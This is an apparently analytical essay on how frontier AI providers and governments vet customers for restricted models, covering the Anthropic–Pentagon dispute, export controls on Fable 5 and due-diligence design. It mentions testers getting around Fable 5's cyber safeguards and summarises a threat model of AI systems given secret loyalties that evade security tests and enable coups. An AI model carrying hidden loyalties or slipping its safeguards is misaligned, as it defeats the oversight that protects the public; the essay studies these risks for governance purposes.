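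Gulf investors aren't necessarily customers, and no public evidence shows that their money has changed an access decision. But if a Qatari security agency applied for a restricted model, Anthropic would be assessing an agency of a state that owns some of its shares.

In the United States, OpenAI has combined easier approval with discounts. Its September 2026 agreement removes a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves usage charges for government bodies until the end of 2028. OpenAI puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people, of whom more than a million already had access to ChatGPT. Licences for the whole eligible workforce would cost about $4.1 billion a year at the old price. Nobody expects full uptake, but the figure gives an idea of the market OpenAI could win once agencies depend on its tools.

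The discount costs OpenAI money now and may help understaffed agencies defend themselves. But a company trying to sign up a whole sector has a reason to avoid checks that slow enrollment, which may help explain why OpenAI approved every verified government body for Daybreak Blue in advance. It still required a separate request and full price for Daybreak Red, where misuse could do more harm, so it did not loosen all its terms for the sake of growth.

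In Anthropic's published procedure, the account team, which manages the commercial relationship, has a role only after approval, when it sends some cloud customers a form so that their negotiated discount applies. This separation is sensible if the company follows it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether an account team can support an application during the review or ask reviewers to reconsider a refusal.

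A share offering would add to the pressure. Investors expect growth, so a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to avoid losing a well-known customer just beforehand. But under securities law, a company that misleads investors about a serious risk can face lawsuits. The company could therefore vet more carefully for risks it would have to disclose and less carefully for misuse that investors will probably never hear about.

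Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it money, such as giving up revenue from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and keeping its limits on military use despite the US government's threats. These decisions are better evidence of sincerity than a published principle. But both are famous and strengthened the company's reputation for caution, so they are weaker evidence of how it treats an ordinary large customer whose case never reaches the news.

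### When caution pays

An AI company has selfish reasons to refuse some applicants, because misuse can be expensive for the seller. In 2010 BAE paid a $400 million fine in the United States after pleading guilty to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery controls. An AI company whose model helped someone attack a hospital could face lawsuits, lose customers and staff, and provoke stricter regulation.

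A provider's financial reasons to refuse a risky customer are weaker than the public's interest in refusal, because the provider counts only its own losses. In a hypothetical case, an applicant has a 14% chance of being a misuser, the public would learn of misuse one time in four, and exposure would cost the provider $20 million. The expected loss is 0.14 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $700,000. A provider that cared only about money would refuse this applicant if it brought in $100,000 of profit but accept an equally risky one bringing in $5 million, so the incentive to be careful mostly affects small customers.

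It is also strongest for misuse that people notice. Victims of a cyberattack know they were attacked, and investigators may trace the attack to a model, but journalists may never find out that a police agency used a model to summarise their messages. Wohlforth and colleagues describe Erickson's view that governments are vulnerable to scandal only where they disclose enough information and campaigners are active enough to use it. AI companies have plenty of critics but disclose little about individual customers.

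Competition weakens caution further, since a refused customer can often go to another provider. *Slowing the Proliferation of Major Conventional Weapons* (2017) argues that a less competitive market restrains arms transfers. Few companies sell frontier models, which should make it easier for them to refuse customers. But having few sellers also gives each company more power to hurt a rival by refusing it access, so less competition could reduce careless approvals while making unfair exclusions worse.

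### What outsiders can't measure

To detect commercial bias, an investigator would compare applicants who posed the same risk but offered different amounts of revenue. If the larger customers won approval more often, or kept their access longer after a violation, that would suggest bias but not prove it, since large customers may also have better security staff and more to gain from legitimate use. The investigator would need the risk ratings that reviewers gave before anyone argued about the contract.

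Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes those ratings or says how often executives overrule a reviewer and in which direction. Outsiders also don't know whether reviewers can see an applicant's expected spending or receive bonuses that depend on sales. Even NSO Group has reported how much of its proposed business, by value, it rejected. A comparable figure from an AI company would show whether it turns down large contracts as well as small ones.

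## Who should judge the customer: the company, its government or an outside body?

Commercial pressure is one reason to take these decisions away from AI companies. The main alternative is their own government, which also has interests and is often the customer. A company is probably the best judge of most applicants because it knows its product and can act quickly, though its government knows more about foreign spies and front companies. Neither is well placed to judge that government as a customer, and no outside body that could do so exists yet.

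### The case for the company

The company that trained a model usually knows the most about how the model fails. In January 2026 Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of its models and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. This is a good argument for a limit on autonomous weapons, since a general who hasn't seen the test results can't know how often the model would pick the wrong target. It is a weaker argument for a limit on mass surveillance, which a model might do very well. The objection there is mostly about what a government should be allowed to know, and an AI company has no special expertise in that.

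A company also has some responsibility for what its customers do. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give states a duty to protect people's rights and companies a responsibility to respect them, whether or not the state does its part. A company whose customer uses its product to harm people should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if it has none. The principles aren't legally binding, but they counter the common argument that a seller has no responsibility for uses that local law allows.

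The best argument against letting the company judge is that an executive who decides which lawful operations an army may use a model for has power over an elected government, but voters didn't choose the executive and can't remove them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon against Anthropic.

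A company can reply that if it states its limits before signing a contract, the government can buy from someone else. This argument holds only while there is another good supplier and the company stays out of individual operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but an executive would have been deciding over the phone whether an operation could go ahead, which is much harder to defend than a fixed limit.

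### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon did not initially regard Anthropic as a danger. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

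Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department's other vendors had never raised them. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

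The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who described the company as hostile. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the memo and the email hard to reconcile.

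OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By its account, the contract allows all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause it published applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement holds the Pentagon to those standards as they stood at signing, even if the government later loosens them. OpenAI got limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic, but it relied on the government's existing rules to define them and on its own safety systems and staff to notice violations. The Pentagon found this easier to accept because OpenAI wasn't putting its own judgment above the law.

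Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts reviewed what he did. They disagreed about his motive.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
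| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The department can exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The D.C. Circuit appeals court held that the law at issue did not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Anthropic argued that it had no way to shut down a model it had delivered. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model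 would shut down during a military operation.

The majority was right that a provider has influence over a customer who needs its next model, but every AI company has that influence. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to sign, and the government conceded in the California case that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive acts of subversion, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues similarly in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors.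 CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the worry is reasonable. On the majority's reading, a provider may be a national security risk because it can enforce a limit on a federal customer.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Until a court decides otherwise, only one of the two designations stands.

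Neither court said Anthropic had to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to do so under the Defense Production Act but never did. A company can therefore still refuse its own government, but it may lose the government's contractors as customers too.

### What a government can add

Governments have a better claim than companies to make decisions about national security. In a democracy, voters can replace the people who made a bad decision, and legislators can question them about it. A government may also know that a respectable research institute is a front for a foreign army, something a company would not learn from an application form. It can also bind every provider, so that an applicant refused by Anthropic can't go to OpenAI instead.

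The June 2026 export order is the clearest example so far of a government using this power over access to AI models. After giving the government a preview, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block the dangerous cyber capabilities of Mythos 5, the more powerful version. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a way around the safeguards. So at least some of the crucial information came from private companies rather than intelligence agencies.

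On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm says the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Texas as well as a foreign intelligence officer. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone in response.

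The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made, particularly to keep foreign nationals out. Other companies therefore couldn't learn from the episode what the government would accept.

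Nationality is a poor substitute for assessing the institution itself. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost access, while Dragos and Cisco, two American companies, kept the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web observed that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. ENISA would probably have rated highly in an institutional assessment, because it answers to EU auditors and courts and its job is to help defend European networks.

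The order can reasonably be defended as an emergency measure. The problem was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, so officials had no time to assess hundreds of institutions, and the controls lasted only 18 days. But Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access, and HSF Kramer warned that businesses outside the United States now had to plan for losing access to American models without notice.

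### Gold Eagle and the approved customers

Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the executive order expressly created no licensing requirement.

In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the US government had cleared. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and temporary, and said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

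The same executive order created Gold Eagle, which the administration announced in July. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse for software flaws. Government agencies and companies report flaws to it, check them and send the most urgent fixes to those who need them. The announcement contains nothing about approving AI companies' customers.

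By contrast, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the lists of partners in Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both statements are in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

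The denial doesn't fully address the report, because approving a release is different from approving a customer list. It also fits poorly with a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. However, CNBC's sources may have confused two parts of the executive order. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the framework for examining models before release is separate from Gold Eagle. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, noted that the announcement did not name the developers that would take part or the infrastructure operators that would see the findings.

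Even without CNBC's report, there is good evidence that the government helps choose customers. OpenAI said so about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic says the government takes part in reviewing every organisation in the top tier of its cyber programme. It is much less clear whether either company could overrule an official's objection.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or public transparency. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan also report wider criticism that, without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could discriminate between companies and leave those they decide against with no recourse.

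An informal process lets officials act on secret information and change their approach as models improve, and it avoids waiting for a formal licensing law, which could take years to pass. But arms export licensing also handles secrets, and its criteria are published. British campaigners could take ministers to court over arms sales to Saudi Arabia because ministers had to apply a written test. A company that the US government quietly leaves off a list has no such test to cite, and may not know that officials were involved.

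Government judgement also loses much of its claim to legitimacy when it is secret, because voters can't punish officials for approving a brutal foreign police force as a customer if they never find out.

### Can a provider judge its own government?

If the home government decides who gets access, no one checks whether the home government itself should have it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) that this check is needed even in the United States, though American companies might think the country's elections and courts make it unnecessary.

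Forethought's argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, so a plan that most of them find outrageous will probably fail. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that security tests don't find. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that makes them much better at planning, persuasion and hacking than anyone else. None of these requires a country to have weak courts beforehand, so Forethought thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

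The argument is speculative, because nobody has carried out such a coup and today's models couldn't replace an army. Full democracies also have a better record than other governments on the abuses that researchers can measure. But that record comes from a period when leaders needed human cooperation, so it is weak evidence about a future in which they might not need it.

Under the decision rule for refusing customers, even a small probability of misuse can justify refusal if the harm would be large enough. If misuse would do 1,000 times as much harm as honest use would do good, the threshold is about 0.1%. Such a small probability is a poor reason to refuse a whole government, since its hospitals, tax offices and cyber defenders would lose useful tools, but a much better reason to refuse particular uses, such as an AI system that would let a president direct domestic security forces without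 human officers.

Forethought's argument also counts against leaving the judgment entirely to companies, because the people who could build secretly loyal systems work there. Forethought recommends that AI developers share powerful systems with several groups, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. This would keep any one executive or official from controlling the most powerful tools, but it would also make a single provider's refusal less effective, since the government would already have other suppliers.

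The Pentagon dispute shows how hard it would be for a provider to assess its home government honestly. Anthropic asked for two limits on use and never said that the department was badly governed. The government responded with measures that, on Anthropic's unrebutted evidence, could have cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company that published a low score for a department's oversight would risk at least as strong a reaction. The government can also hold up a company's releases, as it did with Fable 5.

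Anthropic kept its limits, so a provider can sometimes resist. But it had the money to fight in two courts, and the government still wanted its products. In April, during the lawsuits, Amodei was discussing cooperation on Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. A smaller provider with one large federal contract would probably have signed.

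A provider is therefore more likely to hold to limits that apply to every government than to an assessment of its own government. Fixed limits do less than an assessment because they cover only the uses the provider anticipated, but they don't require it to announce that its regulators can't be trusted. OpenAI's principles include a version of both, but they give the United States a special status, which makes the company unlikely ever to find its own government ineligible.

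### Proposals for an outside body

An outside body could in principle judge a government that no company dares to judge. Most existing proposals address related problems, such as access for researchers or the regulation of civilian AI.

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), by Liang and colleagues at Stanford, proposed a review board for access to models. A developer would announce which models were available, and researchers would submit proposals saying what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would review each proposal and make a recommendation, but the developer would decide. A similar board could review police and intelligence customers, and a company that ignored its advice would at least do so knowingly. The board would need access to secret information, though, and it would restrain the company much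 more if it could publish its advice.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme, in which states would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, for how well they oversee AI. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them, which would give governments a reason to improve their oversight. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so the organisation would not judge defence ministries or spy agencies, the customers providers find hardest to assess.

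One model for that proposal is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Countries send experts to evaluate each other's laws and how well they work in practice, and the task force publishes the results. It also puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", which can make banks reluctant to deal with them. This process is probably the closest existing equivalent to an international assessment of how states govern themselves.

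The task force also illustrates the main problem with an outside body, which is that powerful members are unlikely to be treated as strictly as small countries outside it. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest rating for making information about companies' real owners available, the same weakness that researchers found when they tried to set up shell companies there. The United States never went on the grey list, partly because its system was strong in many other respects. An international AI body that depended on American funding and models would find it hard to fail an American agency.

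The Global Network Initiative's members include Google and Microsoft, along with human rights groups, academics and investors. Independent assessors examine how the member companies respond when governments demand users' data or ask them to remove content. The assessors judge the companies' conduct, so no government has to agree to an inspection. A similar scheme for AI could check whether a provider had applied its own criteria to a government customer. But the Initiative's member companies choose their assessors from an approved list and pay them, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the factory audits in Gujarat.

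A practical multi-country system could be much simpler than any of these. Several governments could notify each other when they objected to a customer, as EU members do when they refuse an arms licence. A provider could also require more than one of them to approve its most sensitive customers. The US government would have less opportunity to use access as a favour or a punishment. It would also have to share intelligence and give up some control over American companies, and nothing in its conduct since June suggests it wants to do either.

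### How it looks to the states being judged

Governments that expect a bad assessment often object to the assessors more than to the criteria. India did so after its 1974 nuclear test led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree on common restrictions. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the international system "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*, because a few countries kept their own weapons while telling everyone else to do without. In 2008 the group gave India a special exemption after the United States lobbied for it. India had made some new commitments, but it had also become a valuable partner, so other excluded countries could reasonably conclude that friendship with Washington mattered more than the rules.

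The same complaint already seems to be emerging about AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that called for international help in building countries' AI capabilities, and for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. China has an obvious interest in weakening American restrictions, but many poorer countries supported the resolution for their own reasons. These countries will fall further behind if their hospitals and cyber defenders can't get the best models, whether or not their police can be trusted.

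A provider can partly answer objections to its judging governments by publishing its criteria, applying them to rich countries too, and telling a refused government what would change the decision. It could also give hospitals in a badly governed country access that it denies to that country's security service. Some governments would still object that their own laws and courts should decide what their police may do, and that a foreign company has no right to add conditions. Hegseth made much the same argument against Anthropic. American officials who accept that argument for the Pentagon will have trouble explaining why it doesn't apply to other countries' defence ministries.

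## How could a provider build an assessment that avoids the known failures?

No outside body is ready to judge AI companies' customers, so a provider has to design its own assessment. It can borrow a lot from advice written for arms and surveillance companies, which also sell to governments that might abuse what they buy. Fairly simple procedures can fix most of the failures in the arms record, but they take time and money, and some of the hardest questions still depend on a reviewer's judgement.

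### What the existing guidance asks for

The US State Department's 2020 guidance is probably the most useful for an AI company, because it covers products that can collect or analyse information about people. It is for American companies that sell to foreign governments or to private buyers close to them. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) summarises it, a seller should examine the record of the buying agency as well as its government, and check whether the country's surveillance law provides for independent oversight. The seller should keep control of the product where practicable, for example by offering cloud access instead of installing software on the buyer's premises. It should investigate further if it finds a warning sign, such as a conflict in the region, but the sign alone doesn't rule out a sale.

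The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020) quotes the department calling the guidance voluntary. The guidance doesn't change export law, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. When the department published a draft, ITIF (2019), a technology policy institute, objected that many companies lack the means to judge how a foreign agency will behave. Small software firms can fairly make this objection, but it is weak coming from a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

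In *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts, recommended that arms makers do human rights due diligence in all cases, even when a government has licensed the export. It also recommended that they publish information about their risk assessments and help repair any harm they contributed to. The American Bar Association's guidance for arms makers, also from 2022, has four stages, which its author outlines in Just Security's *Human Rights Due Diligence*: assessing risk, reducing it, monitoring use after delivery, and investigating suspected misuse. Monitoring can include site inspections and mandatory incident reports from the client.

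Few arms companies seem to have followed this advice. The UN Working Group found that checks on how customers use weapons were still largely absent. Verbrugge, Verbruggen and Merket (2025) report in *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* that company policies mostly concern suppliers and employees. Defence firms told them that the greatest risks often lay with brokers, so the firms mainly check owners and sanctions lists. A properly registered but abusive police force would pass those checks.

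Some companies are exceptions, at least on paper. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, accepts that it should assess human rights risks independently of export controls, and the Forum on the Arms Trade notes that BAE Systems' risk assessments consider the product, the end user and the country. But *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a 2026 draft, concludes that no identifiable arms company has yet met its human rights responsibilities.

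Arms companies argue that an export licence is enough, that they can't get the information they would need for due diligence, and that doing it would put them at a disadvantage. In *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*, Baydas (2025) answers the second argument by pointing out that sellers often train a buyer's staff and maintain its equipment for years. Her answer to the third, that careful companies gain an edge with investors and employees, is less convincing because she gives no evidence that this makes up for lost sales. The law doesn't help much either, since the EU's 2024 due diligence directive leaves out the arms sector. The EU is stricter about surveillance tools. Its 2024 guidelines tell exporters to carry out detailed due diligence on each transaction, according to *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024).

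*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper supported by Google, contains the one framework written for frontier AI. It covers outside experts who test closed models, but not ordinary customers or governments. Its method is still useful. The paper rates how much each type of access adds to each type of risk, then matches controls to the risks. Even someone who can only send prompts might copy some of a model's abilities, while someone who can alter the model poses the greatest danger. The ratings rest partly on expert opinion, and the paper describes them as indicative. The paper also found that access decisions "remain ad hoc", and its framework is too new to have much of a record.

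Some technology companies have gone further than the arms makers. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, checks each sales opportunity for risks from the product, its intended use, the client and the country. If the combined risk is high enough, a special team approves the sale, adds conditions or rejects it. Ericsson's example shows that a large company can build such checks into its sales process, but not that the checks work, since NSO's procedure also looked thorough on paper.

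### What the reviewers need to find out

The provider should first decide which unit it is assessing. For a government, this should be the smallest group with its own chain of command and its own accounts. Anthropic tells applicants to its cyber programme to apply once per organisation, which is sensible for a company but too broad for an interior ministry, which may contain both a passport office and a secret police force. Reviewers should also record who leads the unit and compare the names with earlier refusals, because officers from an abusive Salvadoran police unit later turned up in a new unit that got American support. If reviewers refuse a unit because of its commander, the refusal should cover everyone under that commander, which the American ban on Abdul Raziq did not do.

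Next, reviewers should write down the harm they fear. The Pentagon and the State Department never defined misuse, which made it easier to overlook in Yemen. The description should be specific enough to check, such as "officers read journalists' messages without a judge's approval" rather than "human rights risk." Verbrugge and colleagues cite OECD advice to rank harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to reverse. Reviewers should also consider misuse, diversion and compelled access separately, because a safeguard against one may not prevent another. Better passwords, for example, don't stop a director from misusing the model.

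A harmful use may be legal. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) argue that national laws can fall short of international human rights law, and that governments sometimes signal that they won't obey their own laws. They add that a company that accepts every lawful use in the United States will find it harder to resist demands elsewhere. They would instead judge governments by international human rights law. This would give a provider a more consistent standard than its own values, although people would still disagree about how to apply it to a particular search or military operation.

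For each important fact, the provider should have at least one source that the applicant doesn't control, such as a court judgment, a public audit or a local journalist. American vetters in Colombia approved units without having information that human rights groups had already gathered. Commercial databases can't replace these sources. Verbrugge and colleagues found that the tools companies use to screen customers for ownership and sanctions don't yet properly cover human rights.

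Outside evidence has its own bias, because a country with a free press produces more reports of abuse than one that jails reporters. If reviewers find nothing about a police force in a closed country, they should write "unknown" instead of "no concerns" so that the assessment doesn't reward governments for censorship.

### Making the decision

The reviewers should then choose the least powerful access that meets the applicant's need. Anthropic instead says it will place each applicant at the highest tier that the information supports. This avoids repeat applications, but it can give a team capabilities it doesn't need. The contract itself should name the approved unit and purpose, because German courts held that the end-use declarations for the rifles sent to Mexico were not part of the export licence.

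The form of access matters as much as the tier. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. More careful vetting might not have prevented the leak, but keeping the weights on Meta's own machines would have made it much less likely. Hurel and colleagues also recommend credentials that expire automatically, so that access doesn't continue because someone forgot to end it.

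Reviewers should record the reasons for every decision, including approvals. GAO's auditors found American training files in Morocco and Tunisia with no evidence that anyone had vetted the trainee. The record should state whether the applicant has abused similar powers and what evidence would have changed the result. British ministers avoided deciding the first question about Saudi Arabia. In the riskiest cases, two reviewers should assess the applicant separately, and the applicant shouldn't get any disputed access until they resolve their disagreement. In the State Department's forum for Israel, recipients stayed eligible for aid while officials disagreed.

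Sales staff can help an applicant fill in the form, but they shouldn't see the assessment or discuss it with the reviewers. In Wallonia, the government that licensed the Libyan arms sale also owned the gunmaker. Executives may sometimes have good reasons to overrule a reviewer, but they should have to do it in writing and report it to the board. Reviewers' bonuses shouldn't depend on revenue. The factory audits in Gujarat suggest that a provider should choose and pay any outside assessor itself.

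Anthropic has sometimes involved sales staff in applications to its cyber programme. In an older version of the programme's instructions, it told customers with sales-managed accounts to contact their Anthropic sales representative. In its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, it also directed organisations with zero data retention to their representatives. There is no evidence that sales staff influenced a decision, and somebody has to answer customers' questions, but a representative who handles an application can easily lobby for it.

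### After the decision

The provider should tell a refused applicant the main reason, though it can leave out details that would expose a source. Some foreign governments never learned why the United States had withheld training. The applicant should also be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

People harmed by a customer also need a way to complain. Under the State Department's guidance, a seller should accept anonymous reports and investigate every complaint. If a complaint is credible and significant, the seller should disable the product or limit upgrades and support until the investigation ends. American officials did almost the opposite when they approved new arms sales to governments under investigation. Disabling everything could hurt an innocent customer, especially if a rival filed the complaint, so an AI provider might suspend only the disputed capability.

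The provider should also decide in advance which events will reopen a case. The guidance lists four:

- the renewal of a licence;
- new activities or services for the customer;
- a major change in the business relationship;
- social or political change that could lead to misuse.

An AI provider should also reassess a unit when a much more capable model is released, the unit's leadership changes or the unit refuses to produce logs. Annual reviews alone are too slow, since the Pegasus attacks on El Faro continued for about 17 months.

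Reopening a case is useful only if the provider can act on the result. Allison-Hope and Levine report that in March 2026 the US General Services Administration drafted rules for civilian AI contracts that would give the government an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose. A provider that accepted such a term could have no contractual right to withdraw the model after discovering an abuse.

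Each year the provider should publish how many applicants it approved, refused and cut off, and how many gave up or were still waiting. It should also report successful appeals and decisions that executives overruled. NSO stopped publishing its most useful figures when they might have been embarrassing, so a provider should promise to publish the same figures every year. Some categories may need to be broad to avoid identifying a customer.

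### Two invented applicants

Suppose a provider scores countries from 1 to 100, with higher scores for better-governed countries, and refuses applicants from countries that score below 45. A water utility applies from a country with weak courts and a score of 30. The cyber unit of an interior ministry applies from an electoral democracy with a score of 70. The provider refuses the utility and approves the ministry, which is probably the wrong way round.

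The utility wants to find and fix flaws in the software that runs its pumps. It has no power to arrest people or read their messages, so its country's record of repression is weak evidence of how its engineers will behave. Weak courts still matter, because the security service could order the utility to hand over its account. The provider can greatly reduce that danger by offering the utility a code-scanning service instead of a model it can prompt. The provider should accept only software that the utility can show it runs, so that nobody can use the account to find flaws in another country's water system. The flaw reports would still be valuable to an attacker, so the utility would need to protect them.

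The cyber unit wants help defending government networks and writing code that exploits flaws. Its country has free elections and independent judges, but the minister can authorise the unit to hack a phone without asking a judge. Two newspapers have reported, with documents, that the unit hacked opposition organisers' phones, and nobody has been disciplined. The independent judges raise the country's score, but they never see these operations. The provider should refuse the exploit-writing tool, but could offer a hosted model for network defence with full logs.

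| | Water utility (invented) | Ministry's cyber unit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Result by country score | Refuse | Approve |
| Main danger | Compelled access; theft of flaw reports | Hacking the government's critics |
| Result by this procedure | Approve code scanning for its own software | Approve logged defensive use; refuse exploit writing |
| What would justify more access | Good account security, and a legal structure that keeps the security service out | Judges approve each hacking operation, and an inspector can read the logs |
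| What would justify less | The security service takes over the utility's network | Staff use the defensive account against a critic |

The country score could be right about which applicant is more likely to cause trouble and still lead to the wrong decisions. Say reviewers estimate a 10% chance of misuse or compelled access for the utility and 5% for the cyber unit. If abuse of the scanning service would do twice as much harm as honest use does good, the provider should refuse only applicants whose risk is above about 33%, so the utility passes. If abuse of the exploit-writing tool would do 50 times as much harm, the threshold is about 2%, so the cyber unit fails. By these figures, the utility shouldn't get the exploit-writing tool either, but the cyber unit could have the scanning service.

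Those percentages are guesses, and real reviewers would have to guess too. Facts about countries are the best-tested predictors of abuse, so reviewers who depart from a country score because of facts about the institution have less evidence to rely on. They would also have to decide whether the newspapers' documents are genuine and how long an unpunished abuse should count against a unit. If the hacking happened fifteen years ago under a different government, I would probably give the unit more access, but another careful reviewer might want to see a change in the law first.

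### What it would cost

A full review might take 40 hours of staff time, including local legal advice and interviews. At 1,800 working hours a year, 200 reviews would need four or five full-time staff, which a large AI company could easily afford. Reviewing 100,000 organisations this way would take more than 2,200 people. The provider therefore has to save full reviews for applicants with power over other people and requests for the most dangerous capabilities. Most companies that want help patching their own code should get a short check and a safer form of access.

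Even a well-staffed review takes time, and a hospital under attack can't wait three weeks for an opinion on its country's surveillance law. The provider should therefore offer provisional access to defensive tools, with close monitoring and an expiry date. Some attackers would pose as victims to get this access, which is a good reason to exclude exploit writing from it.

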